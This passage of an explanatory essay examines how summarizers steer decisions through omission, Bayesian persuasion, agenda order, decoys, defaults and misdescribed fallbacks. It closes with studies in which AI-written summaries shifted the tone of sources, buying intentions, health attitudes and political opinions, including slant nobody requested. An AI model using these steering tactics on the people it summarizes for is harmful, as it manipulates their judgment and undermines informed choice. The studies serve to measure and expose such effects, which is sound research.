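Showing the heaviest considerations on each side works well here, giving −2 when the full total is −3. It can fail when one side has a few strong reasons and the other has many moderate ones. If two considerations in favor weigh 5 and 4, and four against weigh 3 each, the full total is −3, but the heaviest two on each side give +3. This pattern is probably common. A new airport, for example, might bring one large financial benefit and many moderate harms to different groups.

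The rule also requires knowing the decider's weights, which the summarizer can only guess. Two council members who weigh jobs and birdlife differently may need different summaries of the same file, because a summary that is faithful for one could mislead the other. Considerations also can't always be weighed separately and added up. The risk of a leak, for instance, may matter a great deal only if nobody will inspect the site.

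### Why withholding might fail

So far we have assumed that deciders take a summary more or less at face value. Economists who study disclosure have a strong argument that deciders should not, and that a summarizer will gain nothing by withholding information. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981.

A seller knows the quality of a product, which is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The seller can prove the quality to the buyer at no cost or stay silent, but cannot lie. If buyers assumed that a silent seller's product was average, they would value it at 3, so sellers with a quality of 4 or 5 would do better to prove it. The remaining silent sellers would have a quality of 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so a seller with a quality of 3 would also prove it. The average would then fall to 1.5, and a seller with a quality of 2 would prove it too.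 Only a seller with the worst product has no reason to disclose its quality, so buyers correctly infer that a silent seller's product has a quality of 1.

Applied to summaries, the argument is that a skeptical decider will assume the worst about whatever is missing. The summarizer who left out the objection with a weight of 6 would gain nothing, because the decider would assume that something like it had been omitted. The argument doesn't depend on honest summarizers or regulation, but it does require conditions that summaries often fail to meet.

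The first is room to disclose everything. Consider a second proposal that is identical to the one with ten considerations, except that it lacks the objection with a weight of 6. Its total is +3, so a decider who saw every consideration would approve it. But its summarizer has space for only two considerations on each side, and every pair of objections they could show also exists in the first proposal, so no summary can distinguish the two. A decider who assumes the worst will reject both, including the one that deserved approval, while one who gives the benefit of the doubt may approve both. The skeptical decider still avoids bad proposals but also rejects some good ones, and people summarizing good proposals can no longer expose the bad ones by disclosing more.

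The second condition is that the decider knows what there is to disclose. A buyer knows that every product has a quality, so they can tell that a silent seller is withholding something. But a value question has no fixed number of considerations. Even with unlimited space, the summarizer of the better proposal could list all nine considerations and still be unable to prove that there was no tenth. Comparing several summaries does not help if they all omit the same consideration. A dependable check requires the full source. Researchers can use it to measure omissions in AI-written summaries, but a busy decider usually cannot.

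Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument breaks down if the seller may not know the quality either. If half of all sellers do not know it and have to stay silent, a silent seller may not be hiding anything. Sellers who know their quality is 3 or more still prove it, and those who know it is 1 or 2 stay silent too. Out of 100 sellers, 50 stay silent because they do not know their quality, which averages 3, and 20 stay silent to hide a quality that averages 1.5. A rational buyer therefore values a silent seller's product at about 2.6, which is more than twice the real quality of the worst product. In the same way, a decider who finds no mention of a harm in a summary cannot tell whether the summarizer hid it or never came across it.

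Deciders must also draw the inference. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a game much like the one with the seller. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could report it truthfully or report nothing. The receiver earned more for guessing accurately, while the sender earned more when the guess was high. Senders disclosed favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones. Many receivers were not skeptical enough when they got no report, so senders earned more by withholding low numbers.

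The senders' beliefs matter for the claim that a summarizer can choose the verdict. Jin and colleagues asked the senders what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. Senders who expected receivers to guess more credulously also withheld more. The senders could predict how people would respond to a missing number well enough to profit from withholding it, even without a theory of framing to guide them.

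Receivers became more skeptical when they got repeated feedback, so people can learn to make the inference. Someone who buys the same goods every week gets such feedback, but a citizen who votes once on a constitutional amendment, or a board that decides once whether to close a hospital, rarely finds out which considerations the summary left out. The inference was also easier in the game because receivers knew that the sender had a number, knew its possible values, and could see that the sender had chosen not to report it. Readers of an ordinary summary have none of these advantages, so they are probably less skeptical, although those who know that the author has an interest in the outcome may be more wary.

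### Influence over a perfectly rational decider

A decider who avoids all of these errors and knows exactly how the summarizer chooses considerations might still give the verdict the summarizer wants more often than they would with full information. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow proved this in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), with the example of a prosecutor and a judge.

The judge knows that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty and convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. The prosecutor, who wants as many convictions as possible, chooses in advance how to investigate and has to report the result truthfully. The judge knows how the investigation works. Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions.

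The prosecutor can win more convictions with a less informative investigation, one that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and clears the other 40. An incriminated defendant then has exactly a 50 percent chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, knowing that only 30 are guilty. The prosecutor doesn't lie or hide any results, and the judge makes no mistake in reasoning.

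The judge gains nothing from this investigation. Acquitting everyone would have been right in 70 cases out of 100. After the investigation, the judge is still right in 70 cases, but the 30 errors are wrongful convictions instead of wrongful acquittals. The prosecutor's advantage comes entirely from choosing how well the evidence separates the guilty from the innocent.

A summarizer can do something similar by choosing how much detail to include. An office might summarize 100 proposals for a council that would approve 30 of them if it read the files. The office says that the benefits of those 30 and of another 30 "may justify the cost", and that the remaining 40 are clearly too expensive. Only half of the first 60 deserve approval, but the council can't tell which, so it will pass all 60 if it approves any proposal with an even chance of deserving it. Asking for the reasoning behind each assessment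 would help, because the office would have to separate the two groups it had combined.

The office would have to keep to its rule, however, and the council would have to know it. If the office could quietly change the description after reading a file, the council would have reason to trust it less. The example also needs a decider who is uncertain about something the summary could reveal. In the example, the summarizer has no influence over people who already know every consideration and how much each one matters to them.

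Even under ideal conditions, the prosecutor can obtain at most 60 convictions, because the judge will convict only if at least half of the convicted defendants are guilty, and only 30 defendants are. The limit falls as the judge requires more certainty. A judge who convicts only when guilt is at least 90 percent likely will convict at most 33 of the 100, only three more than after a perfect investigation.

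## Setting the options, the order of decisions and the default

Whoever writes a question determines which answers it allows. A council, for example, can vote only on the plans in front of it, in the order its chair sets. This is called agenda control, and it can change a verdict even when the deciders have firm preferences and already know everything a summary could tell them.

### Votes that go in a circle

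Suppose that three council members rank three plans for a piece of land.

| Member | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | A | B | C |
| Sam | B | C | A |
| Tess | C | A | B |

Ruth and Tess prefer A to B, Ruth and Sam prefer B to C, and Sam and Tess prefer C to A. Whichever plan the council adopts, two of its three members would prefer the same alternative. The lecture notes *Multidimensional Spatial Voting* compare this kind of cycle to rock, paper, scissors.

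The chair holds one vote between two of the plans and a second vote between the winner and the remaining plan.

| First vote | Second vote | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| B beats C | A beats B | A |
| C beats A | B beats C | B |
| A beats B | C beats A | C |

The plan that enters last always wins, so the chair can get any of the three adopted by introducing it last. This works even though nobody on the council is confused or misinformed and every vote is an honest majority decision.

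Members who see what the chair is doing can vote strategically. If B meets C first, Sam can work out that B would then lose to A, the option he likes least. He gets a better result by voting for C, which then beats A. The chair keeps their power even when members vote strategically, because each order still leads to a different winner. A chair who wants C and expects strategic voting can choose this order, even though A would win if everyone voted honestly.

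McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that this power can extend far beyond three options. The theorem covers majority votes on options that differ in at least two respects, such as how much to spend on wetlands and how much on housing. Each voter has an ideal combination and prefers options closer to it. Unless some option can beat or tie every other, which requires an unusually symmetrical spread of opinion, a chain of majority votes leads from any option to any other. Someone who knew everyone's preferences, controlled the agenda and could count on honest voting could therefore reach any result.

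McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the theorem beyond voters who judge options by distance from an ideal to nearly any smooth preferences, as long as no two people's preferences coincide locally. He added that the final option can even be one that everyone likes less than some alternative.

An invented budget shows how that can happen. Three districts each receive $30 million, and each district's delegate cares only about that district's share. The chair proposes three changes in turn.

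| Proposal | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | Delegates in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 30 | 30 | |
| First change | 40 | 40 | 0 | 1 and 2 |
| Second change | 50 | 0 | 10 | 1 and 3 |
| Third change | 0 | 10 | 20 | 2 and 3 |

A majority gains at each step, yet all three districts finish with less than they had at the start, and $60 million goes unspent. The delegates could avoid this by looking ahead, or by insisting on a final vote between the result and the starting point.

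### How often cycles occur

Real legislatures do not keep moving from one policy to another like this, and political scientists have two main explanations. One is that institutions restrict what people can propose. Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, considered a body that votes on one dimension at a time. Suppose three members want to spend 10, 20 and 60 on wetlands, and 50, 30 and 0 on housing. Voting on wetlands alone, they settle on 20, the middle value, because two of the three would vote for it over any other figure. They settle on 30 for housing in the same way. If nobody's view of one amount depends on the other, the order of the votes makes no difference.

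Shepsle and Barry Weingast developed this into a general account of why legislatures are more stable than McKelvey's theorem suggests. The political scientist William Riker objected that people also choose the institutions. Losers who understand how a rule hurts them will try to change it, so the instability may reappear in disputes over the rules. The rule also gives a summarizer a chance to influence the result, since someone has to decide what counts as a separate dimension.

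The other explanation is that people's preferences are too similar for cycles to be common. If three people rank three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6 percent, produce a cycle. In a very large group the figure is about 9 percent, and it rises with the number of options. But real rankings are rarely random. If everyone agrees that one of the three options is not the worst, there can be no cycle. People often agree in this way when the options are a small, a medium and a large budget, because few people who want a large budget would prefer a small one to a medium one.

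Riker argued in 1982 that cycles and manipulation were common enough to make talk of the will of the people meaningless. In 2003 Gerry Mackie rejected Riker's historical examples and concluded that harmful cycles are rare. Ingham (2013) thinks Mackie greatly overstates his case, and sees no solid evidence that discussion beforehand makes cycles less common. The dispute is hard to settle because detecting a cycle requires people's full rankings, and votes usually record only which option won.

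Even where cycles exist, some results are much harder to reach than others. Feld, Grofman and Miller explain why in *Limits on Agenda Control*, using median lines. A median line has at least half of the voters' ideal points on or to each side of it. The smallest circle that touches every median line is called the yolk, and it marks the center of opinion. A proposal can beat the current option only if its distance from the yolk's center exceeds the current option's distance by no more than the yolk's diameter. A chair who wants an extreme result may therefore need a long series of odd proposals, while a result near the center takes only a few votes. Feld and colleagues conclude that plausible agendas will probably end in the central area.

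### A flying club chooses its planes

An agenda can also defeat a popular option when there is no cycle. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), Charles Plott and Michael Levine describe how their large flying club chose a new fleet by majority vote at a single meeting. Earlier discussions had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly. Plott and Levine, who had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda, arranged the decision as a series of questions that each ruled out some fleets. By their account, the club chose the fleet they wanted.

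For example, suppose that 40 of 100 members want a fleet of large planes, 35 want small planes and 25 want a mixture. The mixture is the second choice of those who want large or small planes, and those who want the mixture prefer small planes to large ones. The mixed fleet would beat the large planes by 60 to 40 in a two-way vote, and the small planes by 65 to 35.

If the first question is whether the club should buy any large planes, 65 members say yes, and the mixture then beats the all-large fleet. If the first question is instead whether to have a mixed fleet or a single type of plane, and members vote for the option that includes their favorite fleet, they reject the mixture by 75 to 25. Small planes then beat large ones by 60 to 40, so the club ends up with small planes, although 65 members prefer the mixture to an all-small fleet. Both opening questions sound like sensible ways to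 narrow the choice.

Plott and Levine followed the club meeting with experiments on committees. They concluded that controlling a group's decision through the agenda alone appears possible "within a range of circumstances", but said they did not know how wide the range was. A follow-up chapter, *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), limits the firm result to committees whose members could hardly talk to one another. In the invented club, the members who favor large planes could protect themselves by agreeing to vote for the mixture at the start, but they would need to know how everyone else planned to vote.

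Members of a committee can also trade votes. Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* reports a laboratory experiment in which committees voted on a known series of proposals. Chairs who controlled the order used it to their advantage. Other members still formed coalitions to support early proposals in return for help later, but they did little to punish the chairs, who repaid support more often than the others.

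### Take it or leave it

Most people who answer a public question vote yes or no on a single proposal, not on a series of them. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out how much power this gives the person who writes the proposal, the "setter". Their setter wants to spend as much as possible, like a school superintendent who sincerely believes in schools. If voters reject the proposal, spending goes to a fallback level that the law has fixed in advance.

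Suppose a voter wants a school budget of 50 and dislikes a budget more the farther it is from 50. The fallback is 20. A budget of 80 is equally far from 50, so the voter finds it no worse than the fallback. The voter will accept anything up to 80, but would much rather have 50, which is not on the ballot. If this voter is in the middle of the electorate and the others judge distance in the same way, a majority will accept 80 too.

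In this example, the highest budget that can pass is twice the voter's ideal, minus the fallback. A worse fallback therefore gives the setter more power. With a fallback of zero, the setter can get 100. If the school board could spend 40 without asking anyone, the most it could get from a vote would be 60, much closer to what the voter wants than 80. Once the fallback reaches 50, the setter can gain nothing. Romer and Rosenthal found that a large majority of voters can therefore be better off when the setter can impose some tax without their approval. They also warned that making government agencies justify their budgets from zero, an idea then before Congress as a way to cut waste, could help the agencies, because legislators would approve a great deal to avoid a budget of zero.

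The same logic applies to a town that must tear down its old bridge to build a new one. The worse the old bridge, the more the town will agree to pay. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best size for the new bridge does not depend on the condition of the old one, as long as replacing it is worthwhile.

Oregon's school districts offered a natural test. The law let each district raise a certain amount without a vote, based on what it had spent in 1916 plus 6 percent a year. This amount, the fallback if voters rejected a budget, varied widely and was zero in many districts. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that districts with a high fallback would spend less than otherwise similar districts with a low one. If voters got the budget the middle voter wanted, the 1916 figure should make no difference. Romer and Rosenthal were still developing the statistical test when they published the model.

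The model assumes that everyone votes, that the setter knows the voters' preferences, and that there is only one vote. If a rejected school board had to return a month later with a smaller budget, voters could reject the first one and wait. The model also assumes that the setter cannot change the fallback, but a summarizer often describes what will happen if people vote no, and that description can have the same effect as changing the fallback itself. If the real fallback is 40 and the summary leads voters to expect 20, they will approve 80, when they would have accepted no more than 60 if they had known the real fallback.

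### Splitting one question into several

A summarizer can also break a question into parts and ask about each one. Suppose three judges must decide whether a woman owes damages. She owes damages only if she had a valid contract and broke it.

| Judge | Was the contract valid? | Did she break it? | Does she owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
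| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

She has to pay if the court votes on the two parts and draws the conclusion from the results, but not if it votes directly on whether she owes damages. Each judge is consistent, but the group contradicts itself. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule meeting a few modest conditions can always avoid such contradictions.

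With three judges who answer each part at random, this happens in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9 percent. In a large electorate it can be almost unavoidable. Suppose a town should approve a mine only if the region needs the jobs and the company is trustworthy. If 65 percent of voters accept each claim, and those who accept one are no more likely than others to accept the other, only 42 percent accept both. The mine wins easily if the town votes on each claim separately, but loses if it votes on the mine itself. Dividing the case into three necessary claims, each with 75 percent support, gives a supporter of the mine the same advantage.

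An opponent can gain from splitting too, if either of two reasons would be enough to justify the mine. If 40 percent of voters accept each reason, again independently, both reasons fail in separate votes, yet 64 percent of voters accept at least one and would approve the mine in a single vote. In either case, splitting the question changes nothing if the same people accept both claims.

### One decider and a list of options

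The tricks with majorities do not apply directly to a single person with a settled ranking, but someone who judges by several criteria can behave like a small committee. If one person's concerns for cost, beauty and safety ranked the plans as Ruth, Sam and Tess did, and that person always chose whichever plan was better on two of the three, the same cycle would appear. In 1954 Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, and 17 of the students had preferences that formed a cycle.

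Leaving out options can steer even someone whose ranking is consistent. A person who ranks four plans from A (best) to D (worst) will choose C if the only alternative is D. A summarizer who can cut the list to two can therefore get any plan chosen except the one the decider likes least. If the decider can reject both plans, the summarizer has less control, because the decider will not accept anything worse than the fallback. The tactic also works only if the decider doesn't know about the missing plans or can't ask for them.

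Adding an option can be just as useful. A *decoy* is an option that few people choose but that makes another option look better. In an experiment that Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky published in 1992, 36 percent of people chose an elegant pen over $6 in cash. When the researchers added a clearly less attractive pen, only 2 percent chose it, but the share who chose the elegant pen rose to 46 percent. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed ranking, under which a new option should never increase support for an old one.

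An extreme option can have a similar effect by making another option look moderate. Simonson and Tversky found that people split evenly between a $170 camera and a $240 camera. When the choice also included a $470 camera, 57 percent chose the $240 one and 22 percent chose the cheapest. A summarizer who wants a council to approve a medium-sized dam could try adding a much larger one to the list of options.

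It is less clear how well this would work on a real dam. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported in 2014 that inferior decoys had an effect mainly when numbers described the options, and seldom when people could see or experience the options. Written summaries of policy are often full of numbers, so decoys may still affect their readers.

### Defaults

The default can change a result without changing anyone's mind, because it determines what happens to people who do nothing. In an online experiment that Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published in 2003, 42 percent of people agreed to be organ donors when they had to opt in, 82 percent when they had to opt out, and 79 percent when they had to choose without a default. Inertia is one explanation for such gaps, but people may also take the default as advice, or treat it as something they already have and would lose by switching.

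Defaults can also affect grave decisions by people with good reason to think carefully. In a study published in 2013, Scott Halpern and colleagues gave 132 seriously ill patients forms on which to record their wishes for future care. When the form had comfort care already selected, 77 percent of patients chose it. The share was 61 percent on a form with no default and 43 percent on a form with life-extending treatment already selected. Many patients still went against the default, and researchers can use comparisons like this to estimate what people want.

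In 2019, Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults and found an average effect of *d* = 0.68, which is a gap of about 27 percentage points on a question that splits people evenly. The results varied widely, and some defaults had no effect or the opposite of the intended one.

The average is harder to trust for choice architecture as a whole. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of *nudges*, changes to how a choice is presented that leave all the options open. They reported an average effect of 0.43 and described the publication bias as moderate. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, thought the bias was severe. They reanalyzed the data with several models of how selective publication might distort the results, giving the most weight to those that best predicted the data.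 They also repeated the analysis with only the most precise result from each study.

| Type of nudge | Before correction | After correction | Most precise results only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information, such as clearer labels | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The title of their article fits information and assistance better than it fits structure. For information, the data favored no average effect by about 34 to 1. For structural nudges, the data were almost evenly divided, and the most precise results alone favored an effect by about 3 to 1. After correction, the plausible effect of structural nudges ranged from 0.00 to 0.43, where 0.43 is about 17 percentage points on an evenly split question.

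Other corrections also bring the overall average down to about zero. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, obtained an adjusted estimate of −0.01. Bakdash and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, found that the published results were missing their low end, probably because of publication bias.

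But some nudges could work even if the average effect is close to zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that these interventions cannot all have the same effect, so the average is a poor guide to any one of them. Uri, Joe and Leif (2022), in *Meaningless Means #2*, go further and argue that such averages are often meaningless, because they include invalid tests and combine results that aren't comparable. On this view, a summarizer could not use either 0.43 or 0.04 to predict the effect of a particular default.

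Research on defaults alone is more favorable, but there is less of it. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* gives an average effect of 0.58 for defaults, based on only 14 results and with a margin of error from 0.17 to 1.00. *Emotion Beyond Bias* describes a larger synthesis of 14 meta-analyses, covering about 30 million people. The average effect was 0.27 for all nudges and 0.40 for those that changed the structure of the decision, although the difference between structural and informational nudges was not statistically reliable. The overall average fell to 0.004 after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, but the researchers who did the synthesis warned that such corrections can go too far.

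Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided much of the problem by obtaining the complete records of two teams that tested nudges for the American government. Most of the results had never appeared in a paper. The average nudge in these trials raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attributed most of the gap to selective publication, which distorts the average more when studies are small.

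The figure of 1.4 points is almost no evidence about defaults, though people often cite it as evidence that choice architecture is weak. DellaVigna and Linos excluded changes of default from their main analysis, and the government teams had tested only two, both in one trial. The remaining 126 trials, with more than 23 million people, mostly involved letters and messages that simplified a task, reminded people about it or told them what others do. These trials are good evidence that rewording a government letter seldom changes much.

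Defaults are therefore probably stronger than most other nudges, but nobody knows by how much. Jachimowicz and colleagues estimated an average effect of about 27 percentage points. If Maier and colleagues' corrected figure for structural nudges applies to defaults, the average effect is only about 5 points on an evenly split question. The higher figure is more plausible where doing nothing counts as an answer and people do not care much about the outcome. A default has much less scope to influence a council vote in which every member must say yes or no.

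Telling people about a default lets them object to it but probably does little to weaken it. George Loewenstein and colleagues tested this in 2015 with imaginary decisions about care at the end of life. They told some participants that the form had a default meant to influence them, and the default had about as much effect as it did without the warning. In Halpern and colleagues' study, the researchers explained the defaults to the patients afterwards and let them revise their forms, but hardly any did. *Emotion Beyond Bias* also reports research in which nudges worked equally well whether or not people knew about them. Their effect did depend on whether people already wanted the option that the nudge favored, so a strong preference for something else protects people better than disclosure does.

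### Whether to ask at all

Somebody has to decide to ask a question before anyone can choose its options or default. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that political scientists overlooked this kind of power because they studied the decisions people made and not the issues that never came up. When somebody decides not to ask, the existing policy stays in place, and there is usually no verdict to examine.

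The school budget example shows when a committee would want to do this. The middle voter still wants 50 and the fallback is still 20, but now the committee wants 30 and anyone may amend its proposal. If the committee raises the matter, amendments will move the budget to 50, which is 20 away from what it wants. If it stays silent, the budget remains at 20, which is only 10 away. The committee therefore does better by staying silent, although a majority would prefer any budget between 20 and 80 to 20. If it could forbid amendments, it would propose 30, because the voters would accept 30 over 20.

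Some places let citizens force a vote by collecting signatures, which weakens but does not remove the power to keep a question off the ballot. Romer and Rosenthal noted that putting forward a new alternative is costly in California-style initiatives, so whoever can afford to write the first proposal may still be able to present it as a take-it-or-leave-it choice. Official testing of a referendum question can improve its wording, but testing usually starts only after someone has decided to hold the referendum.

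## What experiments with AI-written summaries have found

An AI system that summarizes a file chooses which considerations to include, how to word them and what order to put them in, often for someone who doesn't plan to read the original. Some researchers compare AI summaries with their sources to see what changed. Others give different texts to comparable groups of people and compare their answers.

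### How often a summary changes the tone of its source

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had six language models summarize Amazon product reviews and interviews from NPR and CNN. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source text and its summary as positive, negative or neutral. The two labels differed in 26.42 percent of cases.

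Results for individual models vary widely around that average. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, tested only the first four models in the table below and reported 21.86 percent. The figure rose when the researchers added two newer models at a peer reviewer's request.

| Model | Reviews: tone changed | Interviews: tone changed | Reviews: start favored | Interviews: start favored |
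|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

All six models are small or old by 2026 standards, so the rates may not hold for the systems people use now. But the two newer models did worse than most of the others, so the results show no sign that the problem was going away on its own.

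Most of the changes were mild. Among the first four models, at most 4 percent of the review summaries and less than 1 percent of the interview summaries switched between positive and negative. The most common change was from positive to neutral for reviews, and between negative and neutral, in either direction, for interviews.

Some of the changes may also not have been distortions. In one example, a customer praised a tablet's apps and speed, complained about its storage, speakers and battery, and decided to return it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. But the summary mentioned some of the praise, most of the complaints and the return, and many readers would probably call it fair.

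The 26.42 percent figure is rough, because the labels contain errors too. GPT-4o-mini agreed with customers' star ratings on 92 percent of 500 reviews. If its errors on a review and on its summary were independent, about 15 percent of pairs would have at least one wrong label, which is close to the whole rate measured for three of the models. The true share of false alarms is probably lower, because a review that is hard to label tends to have a summary that is hard in the same way.

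A peer reviewer objected that summarizing always involves choosing what to emphasize, and that the study had no human summarizers for comparison. Alessa and colleagues replied that they had picked kinds of text whose tone a summary should preserve, and that people could not write summaries on the scale at which companies use AI. This answer is reasonable for a shopping site but less satisfactory for a council that could ask a clerk to write the summary, because the clerk might change the tone just as often.

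The researchers also measured whether summaries favored the start of the source. They divided each source into thirds and scored how similar in meaning each third was to the summary. They counted a summary as favoring the start if the first third scored more than 0.05 higher than the middle third, and 10.12 percent of summaries met this test. The threshold was a rule of thumb, and the test ignored the final third. The senior reviewer also doubted that all parts of an interview deserve equal space, since a summary would be pointless if they did.

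The Amazon figures may not represent ordinary reviews. The earlier version of the paper describes a random sample of 1,000 electronics reviews, but Alessa and colleagues wrote in their reply to the reviewers that they had taken the 1,000 longest, because earlier work had found a stronger focus on the start in long texts. A value question usually comes with a long file, so long reviews may be the better comparison here. If summaries of such files also focus on the start, whoever arranges the file has some influence over the summary, even without controlling the AI.

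Asking for neutrality did not help much. When the researchers told Llama-3-8B to summarize without bias, cover every part of the text and leave its sentiment unchanged, the share of reviews whose tone changed rose from 14.5 to 15.2 percent. For interviews, it fell from 21.9 to 21.0 percent. The share of review summaries that favored the start of the text rose from 7.0 to 22.9 percent, despite the instruction to cover every part. The researchers tried 18 remedies in all, and none worked for every model and task.

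### What altered reviews did to shoppers

Alessa and colleagues tested whether a change of tone affects hypothetical purchasing decisions. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, they chose AI summaries that had drastically changed the tone of product reviews, turning neutral or negative reviews into positive ones. They recruited 70 people to read either the summaries or the original reviews, which covered products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in about 84 percent of cases, compared with about 52 percent for those who read the originals. Summary readers were also willing to pay 4.5 percent more.

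The paper's abstract and the university's announcement both describe this as people being "32% more likely" to buy. The increase from 52 to 84 percent is 32 percentage points, or about 62 percent in relative terms. The meaning of the 52 percent is also uncertain. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy* reports that participants chose between two manufacturers of each product. If so, the people who read the original reviews chose about as they would have by chance.

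The researchers also picked badly altered summaries for the experiment, so the 32 points are not the average effect of an AI summary. Every summary in the experiment had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one, but in the earlier version of the study, only about 4 percent of the Amazon summaries had done so. If each of those raised purchases by 32 points and the others had no effect, the average effect would be about 1.3 points. Roughly another 4 percent had turned a negative review into a neutral one, which might also help sales. But a larger share had turned a positive review into a neutral one, which might put shoppers off, so the average could even be negative.

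Findings differ on the direction of the slant. In *Soft Deception by Design*, a set of slides on the US Federal Trade Commission's website, Quan concludes that AI summaries of customer reviews systematically inflate sentiment, most of all where consumers are most at risk from poor information. Shoppers rely on such summaries when a product has few reviews and its quality is uncertain, so on Quan's account the distortion is worst where they have the least other information. Both findings may be right, since different models and kinds of review could easily produce different slants. If so, nobody can tell which way an AI summary will lean without testing that system on that material.

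Abeer Alessa, who led the purchase study, suggested that the effect could be much stronger when more is at stake. No result from the experiment supports this, and people who care about a decision may read more closely or ask for the original. However, close reading does not reliably prevent the effect. In the Klan rally experiment, the people who were paying attention seem to have shifted more than the rest.

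### Search summaries about health issues

In a larger experiment, reported in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock pages of search results on four contested health issues. Some pages had no AI summary. Others had one, at the top or in the middle of the page, that emphasized either benefits or harms. Participants then reported their attitude to the issue, their intentions and their support for related policies. The researchers had registered their two main hypotheses in advance.

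The table gives the effect of each kind of summary compared with no summary, in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). A minus sign means people became less favorable.

| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | 0.25 | −0.27 |
| Own intentions | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| Support for policies | 0.04 | −0.23 |

Both summaries changed attitudes, but only the summaries of harms had effects on intentions and policies that were larger than chance would easily explain. When Xu and colleagues compared the two effects directly, they found no reliable difference in strength on any of the three outcomes, so the results don't show that warnings persuade better than promises.

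A summarizer who wants a particular verdict would choose between the two versions, so the gap between their readers is more relevant than how far either group differs from the control group. Adding the two effects gives a gap of about 0.52 for attitudes, 0.30 for intentions and 0.28 for policies. Participants saw the summary on a page of search results, so someone who receives only a summary, with nothing else to weigh against it, might shift more.

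The summary's position mattered less than its presence. Moving a summary of harms from the middle to the top of the page strengthened its effect on attitudes by 0.17. For summaries of benefits, the increase was 0.10, which could be due to chance. Position had no detectable effect on intentions or policy support.

Summaries of benefits changed attitudes and intentions more among people who knew little about an issue than among people who knew it well, but summaries of harms did not show this pattern. On several measures, people who trusted AI more shifted further toward the summary. Xu and colleagues point out that people without good access to professional advice may depend most on these tools. They are probably also among those with the least knowledge to check a summary.

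The summaries in this experiment leaned one way because the researchers needed them to, but ordinary users may get a slanted summary without asking for one.

### Slant that nobody requested

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) separated the slant a model has by default from the slant someone asks for. The 1,912 participants read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and about American student protests in 1968 that led to the creation of Ethnic Studies departments.

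One group read summaries from Wikipedia, and the others read summaries by OpenAI's model GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model only to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they used survey data to give it a set of political opinions. The AI summaries were factually accurate but differed in how they framed the events. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The scale ran from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

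| Summary | Average opinion | Effect compared with Wikipedia (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries moved opinion in the same direction as the deliberately liberal ones, but about half as far. Shu and colleagues also had GPT-4o summarize a wide range of similar events, including race riots and protests against unions, and found that it tended to frame these in a liberal way too, even without the instruction to act as a historian.

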